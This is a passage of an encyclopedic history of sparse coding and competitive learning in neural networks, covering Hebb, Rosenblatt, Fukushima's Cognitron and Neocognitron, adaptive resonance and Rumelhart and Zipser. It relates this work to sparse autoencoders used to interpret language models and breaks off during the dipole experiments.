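# Self-organizing sparse representations, from the Cognitron to sparse autoencoders

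## Local, distributed and sparse codes

A sparse representation describes an item with a few active elements out of many. An artificial neural network is self-organizing if it learns its representation from unlabeled examples alone. From the 1950s to the 1990s, researchers built self-organizing networks whose units competed until each responded to only a few patterns and few were active at once. Since 2021, researchers have applied closely related methods to language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use the main method, the sparse autoencoder, to try to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can name.

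It is not entirely clear how much the new work owes to the old. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as "built directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning". But *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) cites a recent demonstration that many methods for extracting concepts from networks were forms of sparse coding, which suggests that some researchers had used the technique without recognising it. It therefore helps to classify each idea separately. An idea is *inherited* if later researchers cited the older work when they adopted it, or if people brought it from one field to the other. It is *found again* if later researchers reached it without citing the older work, and *left out* if it was known earlier but was absent from the first sparse autoencoders.

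One common type of sparse autoencoder works much like a network that Hinton (1989) considered in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, in which the *m* most strongly driven units would all become active. This similarity does not establish that one descends from the other, which only citations and the careers of the people involved can show. Descent matters for more than credit, because the older work included an idea of what a learned concept should look like, and people who adopted its methods may have adopted that idea too.

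### Units, weights and Hebb's rule

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a single number, its activation. Connections run between the units, and each connection has a weight. In the notation of Hinton's survey, unit *j* first adds up its total input:

x_j = Σ_i w_ji y_i − θ_j

Here y_i is the activation of unit *i*, w_ji is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*, and θ_j is a threshold. A simple function then turns the total into unit *j*'s activation, for instance 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit with two incoming weights of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8 therefore comes on only when both of its inputs are on. A negative weight lets one unit inhibit another.

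Units are usually arranged in layers. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector. Two units give a point on a plane, and several thousand units give a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the activations, such as one unit being twice as active as another while a third is inactive.

Learning means changing a network's weights. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right output for every input. In reinforcement learning, the network gets only a score. Unsupervised learning has neither, so the procedure has to pick up whatever regularities the inputs contain.

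The best-known unsupervised rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. When one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, proposed, some growth or metabolic change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. Hebb guessed that the contact between the cells grows, admitted that there was no direct evidence for this, and called the general idea of such associations an old one. In an artificial network the rule becomes a product:

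Δw_ji = η y_i y_j

The change in the weight is the product of the two connected units' activations and a small constant η that sets the learning rate. The weight does not change if either unit's activation is zero.

A small memory shows how the rule stores associations and how overlapping patterns cause errors. Suppose pattern A switches on input units 1 and 2 and should activate output unit P, while pattern B switches on units 2 and 3 and should activate output unit Q. All weights start at zero. Applying the rule once to each pair, with η = 1, gives a weight of 1 to the connections from units 1 and 2 to P and from units 2 and 3 to Q. When A is presented again, P receives a total input of 2, as it should, but Q receives an unwanted input of 1, called interference, because unit 2 belongs to both patterns. If A and B shared no active units, Q would receive nothing, so the quality of the memory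 depends on how much the patterns overlap.

### Three kinds of code

A code assigns a pattern of active units to each item. The encyclopedia article *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) describes codes by the average fraction of units that are active, which ranges from nearly zero to about one half. Higher fractions are unnecessary because a code with more than half its units active can have every unit switched to the opposite state without losing information.

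In a *local* code, each item has its own unit. A computer keyboard, for example, has one key for each letter. In a *dense* code, about half the units are active for any item. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, gives the example of ASCII, which stores each character as a string of ones and zeros. A *sparse* code lies between the two, with a small fraction of the units active for any item and a different subset for each.

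The choice of code strongly affects how many items a layer can tell apart. With 100 units that are either on or off, there are 100 patterns if exactly one is on, 75,287,520 if exactly five are on, and 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, if any number can be on. A lecture by the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen, *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, gives the number of sparse patterns as roughly N^K for K active units out of N. For five out of 100, that is ten billion, which is too high mainly because it counts the same five units once for each of their 120 possible orders. The approximation still shows how fast the number grows with each extra active unit.

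Capacity is only one way to compare the three kinds of code. The table lists these counts alongside Földiák's ratings of each.

| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units out of 100 | 1 | 5 | about 50 |
| Distinct patterns | 100 | 75,287,520 | up to 2^100 |
| Associations a memory can hold | limited | high | low |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalization | none | good | good |
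| Interference | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of faults | none | high | very high |
| Items shown at the same time | unlimited | several | one |

The last row is easy to check by hand. A keyboard has one key for each letter, so when two keys are pressed together, both letters can still be read. In ASCII, A is 1000001 and B is 1000010. Combining them, so that a position is on if it is on in either, gives 1000011, which is C. Földiák calls such unwanted readings "ghost" items. A sparse code can carry several items at once before ghosts appear.

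Interference and generalization both come from overlap between patterns. If each pattern has five active units out of 100, two random patterns share 0.25 units on average, and about 77 per cent of pairs share none. If each has fifty, they share 25 on average, half of each pattern. In a Hebbian memory like the one above, what the network learns about one dense pattern therefore affects almost every other. A local code avoids this interference but also prevents generalization, because what the network learns about one item stays with that item. Földiák points out that a system with fine enough discrimination never meets exactly the same situation twice, so with a local code its past experience would be useless. Such a system needs some overlap, preferably between the patterns for similar items.

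In *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, Rolls and Treves (1990) compared several learning rules and found that the benefit of sparse patterns in a memory depends on the rule. Nerve cells cannot fire at a negative rate, so two patterns avoid crosstalk completely only if they share no active cells. When a fraction *a* of the cells is active in each pattern, a linear network with a plain Hebbian rule can hold at most 1/*a* patterns without crosstalk. That is 20 patterns if one cell in twenty is active, and two if half are. If the output cells have a threshold, they ignore weak stray signals, and the number can grow as 1/*a*². If the rule instead subtracts each input's average activity before multiplying, a linear network can store about as many associations as it has inputs, and Rolls and Treves found no special benefit from sparse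 patterns.

Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders for image models, gives "Grandmother Cell" as a colloquial name for the sparse coding hypothesis and contrasts it with distributed coding. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother, and Földiák and Endres more sensibly use it as an example of a local code. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. A code with five active units out of 100 can be both distributed and sparse. Hinton added that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between a network and the words people use for its contents. ASCII spreads the letter A over seven binary digits, but it would be a local code in a language whose only terms were "first digit on", "second digit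 on" and so on.

"Sparse" also has two meanings: few units are active for a given input, or a given unit is active for few inputs. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. Földiák and Endres imagine perfectly correlated units that are all silent most of the time and then all active together. The psychologist Daniel Graham stresses in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* that no code is sparse for every possible input; a code is sparse for the kind of input it was fitted to.

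Sparsity alone does not make the units meaningful. If every item were assigned five units at random, the code could be very sparse, but no unit would stand for anything. Földiák considered what the parts of a code stand for a much more significant question than how sparse it is. A code is useful when each unit marks a property that many items share, because similar items then get similar patterns, and what the network has learned about those properties can be applied to new items. Földiák and Endres suggest that a search for sparse codes may find such units because a picture has millions of pixels but comparatively few causes, which are the objects in it and their positions. A method that looks for a few active parts therefore has a fair chance of finding those causes. This assumption about the data may hold for photographs and fail for other kinds of data.

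### Dictionaries

So far the units have been on or off. With graded activations a code can do more than label an item: it can rebuild it. The equation behind most of the later work is

x ≈ Dz

where x is the data vector, D is a table of numbers whose columns are directions in the same space as x, and z is the code, which gives the amount of each direction to add. The set of directions is the *dictionary*. If it has more directions than the space has dimensions it is *overcomplete*, the case that Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined for images. The directions then overlap, and the same x has many possible codes.

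A two-dimensional example shows how one input can have many codes. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), where the third is the diagonal scaled to length 1. The input (1, 1) can be coded as (1, 1, 0), which adds the first two directions, or as (0, 0, 1.414), which uses only the third, since 1.414 times 0.707 is 1. Any weighted average of these two codes also works, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.707). The equation alone doesn't determine which code to use.

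A preference for sparseness selects (0, 0, 1.414), which has only one nonzero entry, over (1, 1, 0), which has two. Counting the active entries is awkward for a learning procedure that works by small adjustments, because the count doesn't change until an entry reaches exactly zero. The usual substitute is the sum of the absolute values. It is 2 for (1, 1, 0), 1.707 for the blend and 1.414 for the diagonal alone, so reducing it leads to the sparse code. The sum of the squares, a more familiar measure of size, would be a bad choice because it is 2 for both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.414) but 1 for the blend, so minimizing it would favor the code in which all three directions are active.

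A sparse autoencoder applies the same equation to a language model, with one layer's activations as x. As Barez and colleagues describe it, it learns an overcomplete dictionary together with an encoder, a small network that estimates z in a single pass, and it is trained to reconstruct x accurately with few entries of z active. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one property of the text, whereas a single unit of the language model often responds to several unrelated things.

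Guessing z in one pass is hard. If each unit's incoming weights are its direction, the input (1, 1) gives the three units activations of 1, 1 and 1.414. Adding up their directions in those amounts gives (2, 2), twice the input, because the diagonal unit reconstructs the whole input and the other two together reconstruct it again. To produce the sparse code, the diagonal unit has to inhibit the other two until they are inactive.

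## Lateral inhibition and the Cognitron, 1949–1980

In lateral inhibition, units suppress other units in the same layer. Much of what physiologists know about it comes from the eye of the horseshoe crab, *Limulus polyphemus*, whose retinal neurons are large and easy to reach, as Liu and Passaglia (2009) note in *Using the Horseshoe Crab, Limulus Polyphemus, in Vision Research*. In 1959 the physiologists Floyd Ratliff and Haldan Keffer Hartline published recordings from a single receptor of this eye. They moved the boundary between a bright rectangle and a dark one across the receptor in steps.

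*Application of the SP theory of intelligence* describes the two conditions under which they did this. With a mask over all the other receptors, the one under study fired rapidly in the light and far more slowly in the dark. With the mask off, its neighbours also received light and inhibited it. The receptor then fired fastest just inside the bright area and slowest just inside the dark one, which increased the contrast at the boundary.

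A small calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose the light has strength 10 on the bright side and 2 on the dark side, and each receptor responds with its own light minus a tenth of the light on each of its two neighbours. A receptor well inside the bright area responds with 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. The last one before the boundary has a dark neighbour and responds with 10 − 1 − 0.2 = 8.8. On the dark side, the first receptor responds with 0.8 and those farther in with 1.6. The difference across the boundary is 8, compared with 6.4 between the two interiors.

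### Runaway activity

Inhibition sharpens the image in the crab's eye, but a network that learns needs it for a more basic reason, which became clear from the difficulties of Hebb's theory. Hebb had proposed that nerve cells that repeatedly make one another fire form a *cell assembly*, a group that can stay active after the stimulus ends. These cells could only excite one another. According to *The Cell Assembly* (Milner, 1957), many physiologists at the time strongly opposed the idea of inhibition, largely because it was hard to fit into the electrical theory of how signals pass between nerve cells, and Hebb seems to have accepted their view.

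Milner, a colleague of Hebb's at McGill University, compared the resulting network to a nuclear reactor. Activity stays constant only if each firing cell causes, on average, exactly one other to fire. In a reactor, a rise in activity slightly lowers the equivalent number, which restores the balance. In Hebb's network, a rise in activity increases the number, because a cell fires more easily when many others excite it at once. A slight excess therefore grows until every cell is firing as fast as it can. Such a network has only two stable states, "full on" and "full off", and neither can represent anything in particular.

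To solve this, Milner added inhibitory cells with short connections. If each firing cell could fire ten others, activity would spread, but the firing cells would also excite the inhibitory cells around them. These would block more and more impulses until only one in ten succeeded and total activity levelled off. Milner also assumed that an inhibitory cell has fewer connections back to the cell that drives it than to that cell's neighbours. A firing cell can therefore silence its neighbours without silencing itself, so the same group can keep re-exciting itself until its cells tire and another group takes over. Milner conceded that the balance depended on quantities nobody had yet measured.

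Before Milner's paper appeared, Rochester, Holland and colleagues had tested his theory and Hebb's by simulating nets of neurons on an IBM 704 (*Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, 1956). Cell assemblies formed, grew and split in a net that started with no organization, but they did not yet behave exactly as the theory required.

### Rosenblatt's spontaneous learning

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt ran into a similar problem with weights. His perceptron had a layer of sensory units, a layer of association units with fixed connections to the sensory units, and a response unit whose incoming weights could change. The response was either +1 or −1, which divided the patterns into two classes. Usually a teacher corrected the response, but Rosenblatt also studied perceptrons that strengthened whatever response they gave. He called this "spontaneous learning", and *Competitive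 Learning*, a later chapter by David Rumelhart and David Zipser, discusses the experiments under that name.

In the simplest version, a response of +1 raises the weight of every active association unit, and a response of −1 lowers it. Each pattern therefore moves the patterns that share units with it toward its own class, and never away from it. Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, concluded that such a perceptron tends to put all patterns into one class, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Two classes can remain if some patterns share no association units or if the weights start out mixed, but the division is usually arbitrary. Rumelhart and Zipser call the results disastrous. A class with a small early majority receives most of the strengthening, gains more patterns, and ends up with all of them.

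Rosenblatt's solution was to keep the sum of the weights into the response unit constant. Suppose there are ten association units, pattern A activates four of them, and the response is +1. The weights of the four active units each rise by 0.6 and those of the other six each fall by 0.4, which leaves the total unchanged. Pattern B also activates four units. If it shares two of them with A, its total input rises by 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4, and B moves toward A's class. If it shares none, its input falls by 1.6 and B moves toward the opposite class. Under the simpler rule, with a step of 1, the changes would have been +2 and 0. With the sum held constant, the effect of one pattern on another is the number of units they share minus the number they would share by chance, which here is 1.6. Patterns that share fewer units than chance would predict push each other toward opposite classes, so two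 classes can both be stable.

The classes were not very useful. In one simulation, Rosenblatt showed a perceptron 20 horizontal and 20 vertical bars in different positions on a 20 by 20 grid of sensory points. In every run, it put ten adjacent horizontal bars and ten adjacent vertical bars into one class and the rest into the other. It grouped the bars by position rather than orientation because a bar overlaps most with its nearest neighbours.

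A constant sum also allows single weights to grow forever, provided that others become equally negative. Rosenblatt therefore tried weights that decay by a fixed fraction at each step. He also subtracted a small constant from the weights and strengthened them only after a positive response. With these three changes, a simulated perceptron learned to separate all the horizontal bars from all the vertical ones, most quickly with a decay of about one per cent. The method depended on the two classes overlapping no more than chance, and the same perceptron did not learn to tell single horizontal bars from pairs of thinner ones. Rumelhart and Zipser recall that in 1959 Rosenblatt had presented the self-organizing perceptron as the first machine "capable of having original ideas", but he considered this arrangement too contrived to be a plausible account of the brain.

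In Rosenblatt's scheme the weights into a single unit compete with one another, while in Milner's the units themselves compete. Christoph von der Malsburg used both kinds of competition in a 1973 model of the visual cortex, in which cortical units inhibited others some distance away and the total strength of each unit's incoming connections stayed fixed. After repeated exposure to bars at different angles, the units came to respond to particular orientations, as many cells in a cat's visual cortex do. This was a better result than Rosenblatt's, since bars in many places can share an orientation. But Fukushima (1975) pointed out in *Cognitron* that learning took place only between two particular layers of the model, and nobody knew whether the same kind of rule could organize a deeper network.

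### How the Cognitron learns

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, wanted a network in which several successive layers could learn. He was motivated partly by an experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among stripes of a single orientation and found no cells in the kittens' visual cortex that responded to lines at right angles to those stripes. This suggested that experience shaped what the cells detected. A teacher could not easily shape the units of a deep network, because it would have to specify how every unit in every middle layer should respond to each stimulus. Fukushima found it difficult to imagine such a teacher in the brain.

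The Cognitron's learning rule adds a condition to Hebb's rule: the connection from unit *x* to unit *y* grows only if *x* is active and no unit near *y* is more active than *y*. (Fukushima's own terms can mislead here. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, Fukushima reserved the name "Hebb synapse" for a connection that grows on a teacher's signal, and called the unsupervised kind a "Brindley synapse".)

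The extra condition allows only the most active unit in each small neighbourhood to learn. Units that lie close together receive almost the same inputs, so without this condition they would all strengthen the same connections and become near copies of one another. Instead, a slight initial difference between two units grows with each presentation, and the less active units can still learn something else. The rule also lets the network repair itself. If the unit that responds to some pattern fails, the next most active unit begins to learn the pattern and takes its place.

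At the start all the weights are zero, so no unit responds to anything and every unit in a neighbourhood is tied. Fukushima let all the tied units learn, but by less than a unit that wins outright. Their input areas overlap only partly, so they do not become identical, and one soon responds more strongly than the others. As a biological basis, Fukushima imagined that each glia cell, a supporting cell in the brain, might deliver a limited supply of some nutrient to the most active nerve cell within its reach. He offered this conjecture to make the rule believable, and no experiment supported it. Rosenblatt had similarly suggested that the constant sum of weights might reflect a fixed total amount of some chemical.

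Weights in the Cognitron can only grow, so Fukushima needed some other way to keep activations within bounds. The solution was a unit in which inhibition divides as well as subtracts:

w = φ[(1 + e)/(1 + h) − 1]

Here e is the unit's total excitation, h is its total inhibition, and φ replaces any negative result with zero. If e = 2 and h = 1, the activation is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. If learning makes both ten times larger, the activation rises to 21/11 − 1, or about 0.91, and if it makes them a hundred times larger, to 0.99. When e and h are both large, only their ratio matters. If the unit just subtracted h from e, its activation would go from 1 to 10 to 100. Fukushima let the weights grow and limited their effect on the activation, whereas Rosenblatt had limited the weights themselves.

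The inhibition comes from a companion unit in the layer below, whose activation is a weighted average of the learning unit's inputs. Fukushima set the growth of the connections so that each time an active unit learns a pattern, its excitation from that pattern increases by twice as much as its inhibition. The ratio of excitation e to inhibition h therefore approaches 2, and the unit's activation approaches 1.

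The equations also determine which other patterns the unit responds to. Take a simplified unit with four inputs that has learned a pattern in which the first two are on. Its weights from those two inputs have grown to a large value A, and its inhibitory weight to 2A. For the learned pattern, e is 2A. The average input is 0.5, so h is A, and the activation is close to 1. If the first and third inputs are on instead, e and h are both A and the activation is zero. But if only the first input is on, e is A while the average input falls to 0.25, so h is only half of A. The unit responds about as strongly to this fragment as to the whole pattern, so although it can reject a pattern with many wrong parts, it is poor at detecting missing parts.

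Fukushima observed that a sparse code arises, though he had not set out to produce one. After some learning, usually only one unit in each neighbourhood gains strength at a time, and strongly active units become sparse across the layer. The next layer then has few active inputs, so the average input is low, and the rule increases the inhibitory weight by more to keep the two-to-one ratio. This makes the units in that layer less likely to respond to patterns other than those they have learned.

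### Mount Fuji

Allowing a unit to learn only when it is more active than its neighbours can waste most of a layer. Fukushima considered a layer whose activations form a shape like Mount Fuji, with a single peak and a wide slope around it. Every unit on the slope has a more active neighbour uphill, so only the unit at the peak can learn.

Lateral inhibition removes the slope. In the simulated Cognitron, each unit first computes a provisional activation. The network then applies the same formula again, with the provisional activation as e and a weighted average of the provisional activations around it as h. A unit stays active only if it exceeds its local average. For example, a row of units might have provisional activations 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. If each average weights a unit and its two neighbours equally, the units with values 1 and 2 match their averages and drop to zero. The peak has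 an average of 2.33 and keeps an activation of 4/3.33 − 1 = 0.2. Units in several parts of the layer can then learn from the same stimulus.

This inhibition has a fixed strength and depends on where units lie in the layer, so a unit suppresses its neighbours whether or not they detect the same thing. In the earlier dictionary example, by contrast, the diagonal unit had to suppress units that detected the same thing it did.

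Fukushima also had to decide how widely each unit should connect. If the input areas stayed small, the network would need a great many layers before any unit could respond to a whole picture. If they grew from layer to layer, the units of the last layer would all have nearly the same inputs. The neighbourhoods for competition would then have to grow as well to keep the units different, leaving only one or a few active for each stimulus. Fukushima allowed that this might suit some applications but rejected it for the Cognitron, because many cells in the brain were thought to fire for one stimulus, and the pattern of firing would correspond to a "concept". A further layer would also receive almost no information if only one unit below it was active. Instead, Fukushima gave each unit's output two branches, one that went straight to the next layer and one that landed at a random distance to the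 side. This let the last layer take in the whole picture while many of its units stayed active. Fukushima chose to spread the code over many units as part of the design, before running the simulation.

### What the simulated Cognitron learned

The simulated network had an input layer and three learning layers, each with 12 × 12 excitatory units and as many inhibitory ones. A unit could receive connections from a 5 × 5 square of the layer below and competed within a diamond of 13 units. Fukushima presented simple figures of the digits 0 to 4 in turn, for 20 cycles. By the end, each digit produced its own pattern of activity in every layer, and most units in the last layer responded to only one digit.

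To see what the units had learned, Fukushima used a method called reverse reproduction. It passes the activity of one unit, or of a whole layer, back through the same excitatory and inhibitory weights to the input layer, with lateral inhibition switched off. The result is a picture of what excites the unit. The picture for a unit in the first learning layer that responded strongly to the 4 showed only the lower right part of the digit, while the picture for a unit in the last layer showed the entire 4. The most active last-layer unit for each digit reproduced the correct figure, except for the 0. The unit for the 0 lay near the edge of the layer and could not receive the whole input, and Fukushima found another unit that reproduced the digit better.

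In the terms of the previous section, reverse reproduction shows roughly a unit's dictionary direction. A sparse autoencoder learns by comparing the reproduced picture with the original, but Fukushima used the reproduction only to test the Cognitron after it had learned.

Fukushima also used reverse reproduction to follow a unit as it learned. He took the last-layer unit that finally responded most to the 2, restarted the network from zero, and examined the unit after each cycle. Nothing appeared for the first three cycles. From the fourth to the sixth, a faint picture mixed parts of the 2 with parts of the 0 and the 1. After the seventh, the unit became more selective under continued competition, and the picture increasingly resembled a 2. It stopped changing after the fifteenth cycle.

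A later simulation tested more directly whether competition was necessary. In *A Self-Organizing Multilayered Neural Network Under Three Different Conditions* (1981), Inanaga trained Cognitrons of the same size with three learning rules and compared them after ten cycles, using reverse reproduction. The first rule strengthened a connection whenever both of its units were active. It worked perfectly when the network was shown only the digit 2, but with all five digits it failed on every one except the 1, probably because the inhibitory connections had become too strong. Fukushima's winner-only rule did considerably better, though it left errors in four of the five digits. A graded rule, under which a unit learned less the more active its neighbours were, did best. It reproduced the digits almost completely and left more units active in the last layer than the winner-only rule did. This is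 a single small study with simple figures, but its results suggest that some competition was essential and that the strictest form was not the best.

The digits had little in common, but the letters in Fukushima's second experiment, X, Y, T and Z, share many of their parts. This time, after 20 cycles, many units in the last layer responded to two or more letters. Some responded to both X and Y, but none responded to both X and T, which hardly resemble each other. Reverse reproduction from a unit that responded to X and Y gave a mixture of the two letters. From a unit that responded to X, Y and Z, it gave a line that all three share.

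Researchers who study language models call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. Fukushima's mixed units were a milder case, because the letters they combined were similar. The unit for X, Y and Z arguably had a single clear meaning, the line those letters share, and looks mixed only if it is described by letter. Fukushima also counted generously, including any response, however weak.

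Even so, single units were often not enough to identify a letter. The unit that best reproduced the T still got part of it wrong, and the other units did worse, but the last layer as a whole reproduced the T completely. Fukushima concluded that the pattern across all the units of the last layer, rather than any single unit, generally identifies the stimulus. This fits the reason Fukushima had given for keeping many units active. One of the earliest deep self-organizing networks therefore had a distributed code in its final layer.

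### The Neocognitron

The Cognitron treated the same figure in two positions as two different patterns, which was a serious weakness in practice. Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) kept the multilayered design, divisive inhibition and unsupervised competitive learning, and added tolerance for shifts in position.

The Neocognitron followed a model of the visual system by the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, in which *simple cells* detect a feature at one place and *complex cells* respond to it anywhere within a small region. Each stage has a layer of S-cells, which learn, followed by a layer of C-cells, whose connections are fixed. Both kinds are arranged in planes. The S-cells in a plane share the same incoming weights, but each cell applies them at a different position, so the plane detects a single feature across the whole picture. A C-cell receives connections from a small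 group of S-cells in one plane and responds if any of them is strongly active. If the feature moves a little, a different S-cell responds and the C-cell stays on.

Each later stage combines features from the previous one and tolerates somewhat larger shifts. Fukushima illustrated this with the letter A. Some first-stage planes detect the peak at the top and the junctions where the crossbar meets the sides. An S-cell in the second stage responds when these features appear in roughly the right arrangement, but inhibition prevents it from responding if other features, such as the ends of lines, also appear. The cell still responds if the features shift slightly, so the network can also recognize a somewhat distorted A.

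Competition now takes place between planes. For each small region of the picture, the most active S-cell among all the planes becomes a candidate. If a plane has several candidates, only the strongest wins. The winning cell learns as in the Cognitron, and every other cell in its plane copies its weight changes. Each plane therefore acts as a single unit did in the Cognitron, and two planes are unlikely to learn the same feature. Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether a real nervous system could keep so many sets of connections identical during learning.

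The simulated network had three stages with 24 planes in each layer. Its input was a picture of 16 by 16 points, and its final layer had 24 C-cells, one per plane. Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each and at random positions. Afterwards each digit activated exactly one of the final C-cells, a different one for each digit. Shifts in position and slight changes in shape or size did not affect the response. A network trained on the letters X, Y, T and Z also learned to tell them apart.

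The final layer therefore had a local code, which Fukushima had avoided five years earlier. In the last stage of the Neocognitron, S-cells compete across the entire layer, so only one plane can learn from each presentation. In the earlier paper, Fukushima had expected this arrangement to leave only one or a few units active per stimulus. The match between cells and digits came at least partly from the size of the competing group, so it is weak evidence that competition by itself leads to one unit per concept. Fukushima saw a biological parallel, and suggested that cells in a monkey's brain that respond to specific shapes, such as the silhouette of a hand, might correspond to "grandmother cells".

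The middle layers still shared their units among patterns. A plane that detects a corner is useful for any figure with such a corner, so Fukushima argued that the number of planes would not have to grow much with the number of patterns. In the one test with more patterns, which used all ten digits, the network learned to recognize them correctly if Fukushima adjusted the parameters properly and presented the figures skilfully, but small deviations in either had a critical effect. Fukushima blamed the limit of 24 planes per layer and expected a larger network to be reliable, but the computer did not have enough memory for one.

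Later convolutional networks, which became the standard design for image recognition, share the Neocognitron's basic structure but not its self-organized learning. They apply one set of weights at every position, usually alternate such layers with layers that tolerate small shifts, and combine simple features into more complex ones. From the late 1980s, Yann LeCun and others trained such networks on labelled pictures with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. Nobody had to specify the correct responses for the middle layers, because backpropagation works out their corrections from labels that give only the final answer. Units no longer had to win against their neighbours to learn, and a unit in a middle layer could learn to respond to any mixture of features that helped to reduce the error.

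## Competitive learning, 1976–1990

Fukushima trained the Cognitron on four or five figures for 20 cycles, too little to show whether this kind of learning ever settles. In 1976 the mathematician Stephen Grossberg proved that, in a similar network, each pattern eventually stays with one unit permanently if the patterns are sparse enough or there are enough units. Otherwise, patterns can keep moving from one unit to another for as long as the network learns. Rumelhart and Zipser summarize the result in their chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986).

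The unit that wins a given input can change during learning. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and two units have weights of 2 and 8. The unit whose weight is closer to the input wins, and its weight moves halfway toward the input. At first, the unit at 8 would win an input of 6. Then the inputs 4.8, 5.6 and 6.2 arrive in that order. The unit that started at 2 narrowly wins all three, and its weight moves to 3.4, then 4.5, then 5.35. This unit would now win an input of 6.

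Carpenter (1991), in *Neural Network Models for Pattern Recognition and Associative Memory*, gives two causes of such instability. First, the winning unit may match the input poorly and win only because the others match it worse, and an unusual input then pulls it away from what it had learned. Second, even if every match is good, each step moves the weights toward the current input and away from earlier ones, so many small steps can change a unit's weights greatly. Some researchers slowed the learning down, but then they had to present each pattern very many times. Others stopped it after a while, which left the network unable to learn anything new.

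Grossberg's solution was adaptive resonance theory, in which a winning unit must pass a test before it can learn. In the network described in *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1986), the winner sends the input layer a template of the features its category has kept so far. If the template matches too little of the input, another part of the network switches the winner off until the input ends, and the network tries another unit. The search stops at a unit whose template matches well enough, or at an unused unit, which then starts a new category.

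A setting called vigilance determines how good the match must be. Suppose a template must cover 80 per cent of the input's active features. Two three-feature patterns that share two features match by 67 per cent, so they go into separate categories. Two 31-feature patterns that share 30 features match by 97 per cent, so they go into the same category. The template then drops the feature that the second pattern lacks. A dropped feature cannot return, because only features present in both the input and the template stay active during the comparison. Templates can therefore only shrink, and the categories eventually stop changing. Carpenter and Grossberg proved this for any list of binary patterns, presented in any order.

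In Teuvo Kohonen's maps, from the early 1980s, the winner's neighbours in the layer also move toward the input, and the neighbourhood shrinks as training goes on. Fukushima had made nearby units compete so that they would become different, but in Kohonen's maps they learn together and become similar, so a unit's position in the layer gives some indication of what it detects. The brain contains many maps of this kind, such as those in the auditory cortex, where nearby places respond to similar sounds. Tavan (1994) credits the basic principle of their self-organization to work by Willshaw and von der Malsburg in 1976 and 1977.

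### Rumelhart and Zipser's clusters

Rumelhart and Zipser first published their study of competitive learning in 1985. They took the idea of competition from earlier work, and named Rosenblatt, von der Malsburg, Grossberg, Fukushima and Kohonen as predecessors. They wanted the simplest system that had the essential properties, and they were more interested in the features that units learned to detect than in how well the network classified patterns.

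Rumelhart and Zipser (1985) divided each layer into clusters. All the units in a cluster receive the same inputs, and the one with the largest weighted sum takes the value 1 while the rest take 0. A cluster of two units therefore acts as a yes-or-no feature, and a larger cluster sorts the patterns into as many groups as it has units. A layer with several clusters has one active unit in each, so the code is local within a cluster but can be distributed across the layer.

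Only the winner learns, by a rule that Rumelhart and Zipser took from von der Malsburg:

Δw_i = g(c_i/n − w_i)

Here w_i is the weight from input line *i*, c_i is 1 if that line is active and 0 otherwise, n is the number of active lines, and g is the learning rate. Each unit's weights add up to 1. The rule reduces each of the winning unit's weights by a fraction g, then divides the total removed equally among the weights from the active lines. Suppose g is 0.1, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two of the three lines are active. Reducing each weight by a tenth leaves 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. Adding half of the removed 0.1 to each of the first two gives new weights of 0.5, 0.32 and 0.18. If the unit kept winning for this pattern alone, its weights would approach 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

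If a unit wins for several patterns, its weights end up near the average of those patterns. If it wins equally often for a pattern with lines 1 and 2 active and for one with lines 1 and 3 active, its weights for lines 1, 2 and 3 approach 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. When all the patterns have the same number of active lines, each weight becomes proportional to the probability that its line is active when the unit wins. The weights therefore show the unit's typical input, and a researcher can read them without a separate procedure like Fukushima's reverse reproduction.

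Rumelhart and Zipser also described the rule geometrically. Each pattern is a point on a sphere with one dimension per input line, and similar patterns lie close together. Each unit's weights give another point that is only approximately on the same sphere, since the rule fixes the sum of the weights and not the length of the vector. The unit nearest to a pattern wins and moves part of the way toward it. If the patterns form three well-separated groups and the cluster has three units, one unit should end up near the middle of each group.

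If the patterns do not form such groups, the units may never settle. Grossberg pointed out in 1987 that his 1976 analysis had shown all of Rumelhart and Zipser's models to be unstable in this way. The two had acknowledged this in a footnote. Most of their experiments used far more patterns than units and had no perfectly stable classification, so they looked for arrangements that would last a long time.

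### What the clusters found

The simplest experiments used *dipoles*, patterns in which exactly two input lines are active. Rumelhart and Zipser treated 16 lines as the points of a 4 by 4 grid and presented only the 24 dipoles that join neighbouring points. The network had no information about the grid except which lines were active together. Yet after 400 presentations, each unit in a cluster of two responded to a connected half of the grid. The dividing line was usually horizontal or vertical and occasionally diagonal, and it varied between runs with the starting weights and the order of the patterns.

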